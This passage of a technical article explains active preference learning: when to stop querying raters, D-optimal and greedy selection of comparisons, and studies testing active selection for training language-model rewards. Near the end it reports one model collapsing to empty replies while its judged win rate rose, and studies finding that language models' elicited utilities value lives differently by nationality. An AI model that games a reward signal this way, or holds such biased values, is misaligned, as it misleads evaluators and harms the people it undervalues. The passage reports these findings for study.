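The program stops if even the best query has a negative net value. A query's cost can depend on how long it takes to answer, how hard it is to interpret, or how many similar queries the person has already seen.

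To use this rule, the engineer has to decide how much of the owner's time one bit is worth. Suppose he settles on a minute. A ten-second question is then worth asking only if it carries more than 0.17 bits. In the three-candidate example, comparing A with B carries 0.39 bits, so he asks her to do it. If she chooses the faster run, a similar question carries 0.23 bits, and he asks that too. If she chooses the faster run again, the next such question would carry only 0.14 bits, so he stops. But if her two answers disagree, the next question would carry 0.22 bits, so he should continue.

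Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping is optimal exactly when no single question is worth its cost. The proof uses diminishing returns. Each question in a list chosen in advance adds no more on average than it would alone, so if no single question is worth its cost now, the list can't be worth its total cost.

However, the rule can stop an active learner too early, because the learner can use each answer to decide whether to ask another question. Suppose again that the engineer is 90% sure of weights (0.8, 0.2) and gives the other 10% to (0.2, 0.8), and that the effort of each question is worth 0.25 bits. Asking about A versus B provides 0.24 bits, so under the rule he would stop. But he could ask it anyway, and ask a similar question only if the owner surprises him by choosing B. She does this 17% of the time, and the second question then provides 0.58 bits. On average, this plan provides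 about 0.04 bits more than its effort is worth. The rule is still a sensible way to avoid pointless questions.

They tested the rule with simulated raters in four tasks. One version assigned every query the same cost, and another assigned a lower cost to queries whose two options differed mainly in one feature. They set the costs using 100 simulated raters and tested them on 100 others. The rule usually stopped near the point where total information minus total cost was highest. These tests show that the rule can balance information against cost when the cost is known, but not how many questions it would save a real person or whether that person would agree with the cost assigned to their time.

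The rule also assigns value to information that can't affect the decision, such as the answer to A versus B when the compromise plan was Z = (4, 4). If the engineer has only one decision to make, he can compare the effort a question takes with its value of information, or stop once the expected loss is small enough, as Chajewska and colleagues did.

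## Does active selection help when comparisons train language models?

Suppose the café owner also wants a chatbot to answer complaints about cold lunches. The engineer starts with a language model that writes fluent English but hasn't been trained to write replies the owner would be happy to send. A query now consists of a customer's message, called the prompt, two possible replies, and the question of which reply is better.

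For this task, the network's internal representation of the prompt and reply, a long list of numbers, replaces the hand-written features φ. According to Liu and colleagues, this list has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and 12,288 in GPT-3. The model can generate as many replies as the engineer likes, and sixteen replies to one prompt make 120 pairs. Developers usually buy the answers, or labels, in large batches from many raters, so the learner can't update after each one.

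The linear theory still applies if the engineer freezes the network and trains only a linear reward head, a final layer that computes w·φ. Developers often train the whole network instead, so the representation changes with every update and calculations based on the old one are only approximate.

### The information in one comparison

Let ψ again be the difference between the two options' features, and let w absorb β, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·ψ)) is the probability that the rater chooses the first reply. If y is 1 when she does and 0 when she doesn't, the log-likelihood of her answer is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p). Its gradient with respect to w is (y − p)ψ. The Fisher information is the expected outer product of this gradient with itself:

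I = E[(y − p)²] ψψᵀ = p(1 − p) ψψᵀ.

The outer product ψψᵀ is a table with ψᵢψⱼ in row i and column j. For runs A and B, with weights of (0.5, 0.5), ψ is (4, −4) and p is 0.5, so the rows of I are (4, −4) and (−4, 4). Adding the I matrices for independent answers gives a total whose inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated weights.

To compare two sets of questions, the engineer must reduce each total to a single number. D-optimal design uses the determinant, because a larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible weights. Ten copies of A versus B have a determinant of zero, since they give no information about the sum of the two weights. The rule therefore avoids filling a batch with near copies of one question. With 4,096 features, the determinant is zero for any set of fewer than 4,096 comparisons, so programs add a small prior term to every direction.

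The formula for I contains a tension. Close calls make p(1 − p) large, but enlarging the feature difference usually pushes p towards 0 or 1. Suppose the engineer can exaggerate the same difference between two replies as much as he likes:

| Utility difference, w·ψ | Probability of choosing the better reply | p(1 − p) | Relative information, (w·ψ)² p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.06 |
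| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

The most informative version is one the rater gets right about 92% of the time. The engineer can do better with replies that differ greatly but are about equally good, such as a generous refund with a curt apology and a warm apology with no refund. But p depends on the weights he is trying to learn, so he has to use the current estimate, which may be poor in early rounds.

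Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested D-optimal design with representations from three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The prompts came from Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. A small neural network computed the reward, and the selection rule used the inputs to that network's last layer as features. Existing reward models supplied the labels, in batches of 125 to 1,000. Among eight methods, two versions of D-optimal design ranked new replies most accurately and varied least between runs. They did better with smaller batches, which let the program retrain more often.

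Shen and colleagues also tried comparing a reply to one prompt with a reply to another. This improved the results of every method, perhaps partly because such comparisons reveal the offsets between prompts, which comparisons within a single prompt leave undetermined. The gain may not carry over to people, because a reward model can easily score a poem against an answer about taxes, but a human rater might not know what it means to ask which is better.

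### How many labels are enough?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design has the wrong aim if the engineer only needs to know which reply is better in each pair. Suppose he estimates the utility difference in one pair as 3 ± 2 and in another as 0.2 ± 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is clear. The second could still have either sign, so a label for that pair is more useful. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest

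D − |ŵ·ψ|,

where ŵ is the current estimate of the weights and D is the half-width of the confidence interval. The scores here are −1 and 0.3, so the rule chooses the second pair.

They also designed a longer procedure with a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, it stops after a bounded number of labels and correctly predicts the better reply in every pair in the pool. The main term in the bound is proportional to

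ρ* = min_λ max_ψ [ ψᵀH(λ)⁻¹ψ / (w·ψ)² ].

Here λ is the share of labels given to each pair, and H(λ) is the average Fisher information of a label under those shares. The numerator measures how uncertain a pair's utility difference remains, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. If all the differences were half as large, roughly four times as many labels would therefore be needed. This bound depends on how small the utility differences are in a particular pool, whereas earlier bounds covered the worst case for a given number of features.

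Zhao and Jun illustrate the benefit with d pairs that each differ in only one feature. The utility difference is a small number ε in one pair and 1 in all the others. A rule that always reduces the largest uncertainty needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it keeps selecting pairs for which the preferred option is already clear. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions give 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

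The guarantee holds only if the true reward is linear in fixed features, the choice model is known and there are no exact ties. The engineer also needs to know in advance how small p(1 − p) can get. The procedure may query the same pair many times, and the answers must be independent. After choosing its queries adaptively, the procedure repeats them all, because the confidence bound doesn't cover an estimate based on answers collected during adaptive selection.

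The main term in the theorem's label count is within a constant factor of a lower bound that applies to every method with the same guarantee. The factor depends on the log-odds of the easiest question in the pool. It is about 1.2 if they are 2 and about 50 if they are 6. The other terms can be enormous. With 4,096 features and δ = 0.05, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives hundreds of billions of labels. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining which pairs are worth labeling than for setting a budget.

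In experiments with more practical versions, Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human labels already recorded in Anthropic's dataset, using frozen representations from Gemma 2 2B and batches of 50. Over 50 runs, its selections led to more accurate predictions of held-out preferences than random selection or four other active rules. D-optimal design did well early on but improved little afterward, while a rule that picked comparisons with predicted preferences closest to even started slowly and almost caught up.

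Zhao and Jun then used the learned rewards to choose the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, and evaluated the choices with two other reward models. The greedy rule had better average results than each of the five alternatives, though some of the confidence intervals included zero and the advantage over D-optimal design was small. This is some of the better evidence for active selection because people supplied the training labels. However, the experiment trained only a linear head, and they leave open how a better reward model affects the final language model.

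They tested the procedure behind the guarantee only on artificial data, with 100 pairs and 15 features. After about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, it had settled the sign of more pairs than any of the five alternatives. Even 10,000 labels is about 100 per pair, while a typical text dataset has one or a few.

### Choosing who answers

The engineer can choose raters as well as comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe methods that score every combination of a comparison and a rater, then query the one with the highest score. If rater j has rationality coefficient βⱼ, her log-odds are βⱼw·ψ, and the Fisher information becomes βⱼ² p(1 − p) ψψᵀ.

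Suppose two raters have β = 2 and β = 1. When the utility difference is 0.5, the more reliable rater's answer carries 3.3 times as much information about the difference. But when the difference is 4, the less reliable rater's answer carries about 13 times as much, because the reliable rater hardly ever makes the mistakes that would reveal the size of such a large difference. The less reliable rater's advantage depends on the logistic curve being right and on knowing both coefficients. If the engineer only wants to know which reply is better, the more reliable rater is the better choice in both cases.

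Liu and colleagues also describe a method that lets a rater's reliability vary with the type of prompt and uses D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the rater together. For example, it might send medical questions to a nurse and coding questions to a programmer.

Selecting raters can also change whose preferences the model learns. Suppose older customers answer more consistently than younger ones and like more formal replies. A rule that favours consistent raters will send older customers more questions, and the chatbot will become more formal. Liu and colleagues therefore ask what the estimate should represent, for example average utility, the utility of a subgroup or a separate utility for each person. The engineer has to decide this before judging which rater is most informative.

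### Tests against random selection

Choosing which pairs to label helps only if the chosen pairs train a better model than the same number of random pairs would. An early positive result came from *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Its best method, double Thompson sampling, samples plausible reward functions from the learner's current uncertainty and shows the rater replies that score highly under different samples. This took far fewer queries to reach a high level of performance than showing pairs sampled directly from the language model. But the answers were used to train only the reward model, and the language model that wrote the replies stayed fixed.

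In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both. They used a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma and 200,000 training prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. The model wrote sixteen replies to each prompt. Then 100 small networks predicted the rater's choice for every pair of replies, and the program sent the rater the pair for which the predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues had tried the same disagreement rule with three networks.

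In one of their examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The rule gives a low score to the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and a high score to the pair "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would sometimes use a label on the first pair.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a standard procedure that used 200,000. However, the standard procedure collected all its replies from the starting model, while the new method kept updating the model and labelling its latest replies. The tenfold saving therefore combines the benefits of continual updating and active selection. Asghari and colleagues also tested continual updating with random pairs, which is a fairer baseline for judging active selection. It did much better than the standard procedure, and active selection did better still.

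They also project a thousandfold saving, with one million labels achieving what would otherwise take one billion. This projection extends the standard procedure's curve to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment, so it is a guess about the shape of the curve. All the labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, with fixed preferences and no fatigue.

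Several other experiments train the language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. In the usual procedure, the policy seeks a high reward but pays a penalty, with strength τ, for straying from the starting model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(reward/τ) and rescales the results. Rearranging gives

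reward = τ ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when a rater compares two replies to the same prompt. DPO can therefore put the difference between the two logarithms into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model until it predicts the rater's choices. If training doubles the probability of one reply and halves that of the other, the implied reward difference is τ ln 4, or about 1.4τ.

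*ActiveDPO* (2025) selects 50 pairs per round for this kind of training and reports better performance per label than random selection. Reward models supplied the labels for newly written replies. A competing active selection rule did well with Gemma but did worse than random selection with Llama 2, so a rule that works for one model may not work for another.

The most direct negative evidence comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples each for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Random and active selection had the same labelling budget. Reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels and also judged how often the trained model's reply beat the starting model's. The table averages the harmlessness results of three of the models, each trained three times:

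| Source of labels and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in benchmark accuracy, random | Change in benchmark accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 70% | +0.3 points | +0.9 points |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | 71% | 69% | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Beaver, a safety reward model | 67% | 75% | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 84% | 97% | −9.7 | −1.1 |

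With GPT-5-mini, random selection had a higher win rate than active selection for all three models, and for one of them the rates were 85% and 66%. With Skywork, the two methods performed about the same. Active selection had higher averages with Beaver and DeBERTa, mostly because some of the runs using random selection collapsed. These averages are unreliable, since one collapse among three runs can change them a great deal.

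The win rate could also be misleading. In one run labelled by Beaver, Gemma 2B gradually stopped writing until it gave only empty replies, yet its win rate rose above 70%. Oh and colleagues therefore tested general abilities separately on seven standard benchmarks. They conclude that active selection may prevent some collapses in fragile models but doesn't reliably produce better results from the same number of labels.

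This result applies to one active rule, which picked the prompts on which the model's replies varied most, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Those pairs have the smallest p(1 − p), so they would often score low on Fisher information. The experiment doesn't show that D-optimal design or selection by disagreement would also fail. Oh and colleagues suggest a more general reason for the result, that a modern language model already produces such useful replies that it learns enough from random pairs. They did not test this with very large models, where the effect could be stronger or weaker.

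Active selection also took about 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. *ActiveDPO* argues that such extra computation is justified because human labels are usually far more expensive. That is reasonable when a doctor compares medical advice, but much less so when another language model supplies the labels.

Studies may disagree partly because their uncertainty estimates differ in quality. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling. When an active selection rule fails with a generic starting model, the cause may be poor uncertainty estimates rather than active selection itself.

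### When the model is the rater

The same methods can estimate a utility function from a language model's own choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between described outcomes and fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has an average utility and a variance. They selected many of the pairs adaptively. Larger models' choices contained fewer cycles and fitted a utility function better. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing because they implied that a model valued human lives differently by nationality.

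Critics question whether such utilities are properties of the model or results of how the experimenters ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' answers to questions about values can change considerably with the format. A forced choice also makes a model pick one life over another when it might otherwise have called them equal.

A model's habit of choosing the first option can be hard to separate from its preferences. Suppose A's true utility to the model exceeds B's by 0.5, but this habit adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The model chooses A 97% of the time when A comes first and 8% of the time when A comes second. Averaging the percentages gives 52%, which implies a utility difference of only 0.09. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers 0.5, provided the habit is equally strong in both orders.

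A good fit doesn't settle the dispute, because a model could answer consistently under one wording and give different but equally consistent answers under another. A stronger test would fit the utilities with one wording and use them to predict choices under other wordings, when an "equal" option is offered, and in tasks where the model has to act on its preference.
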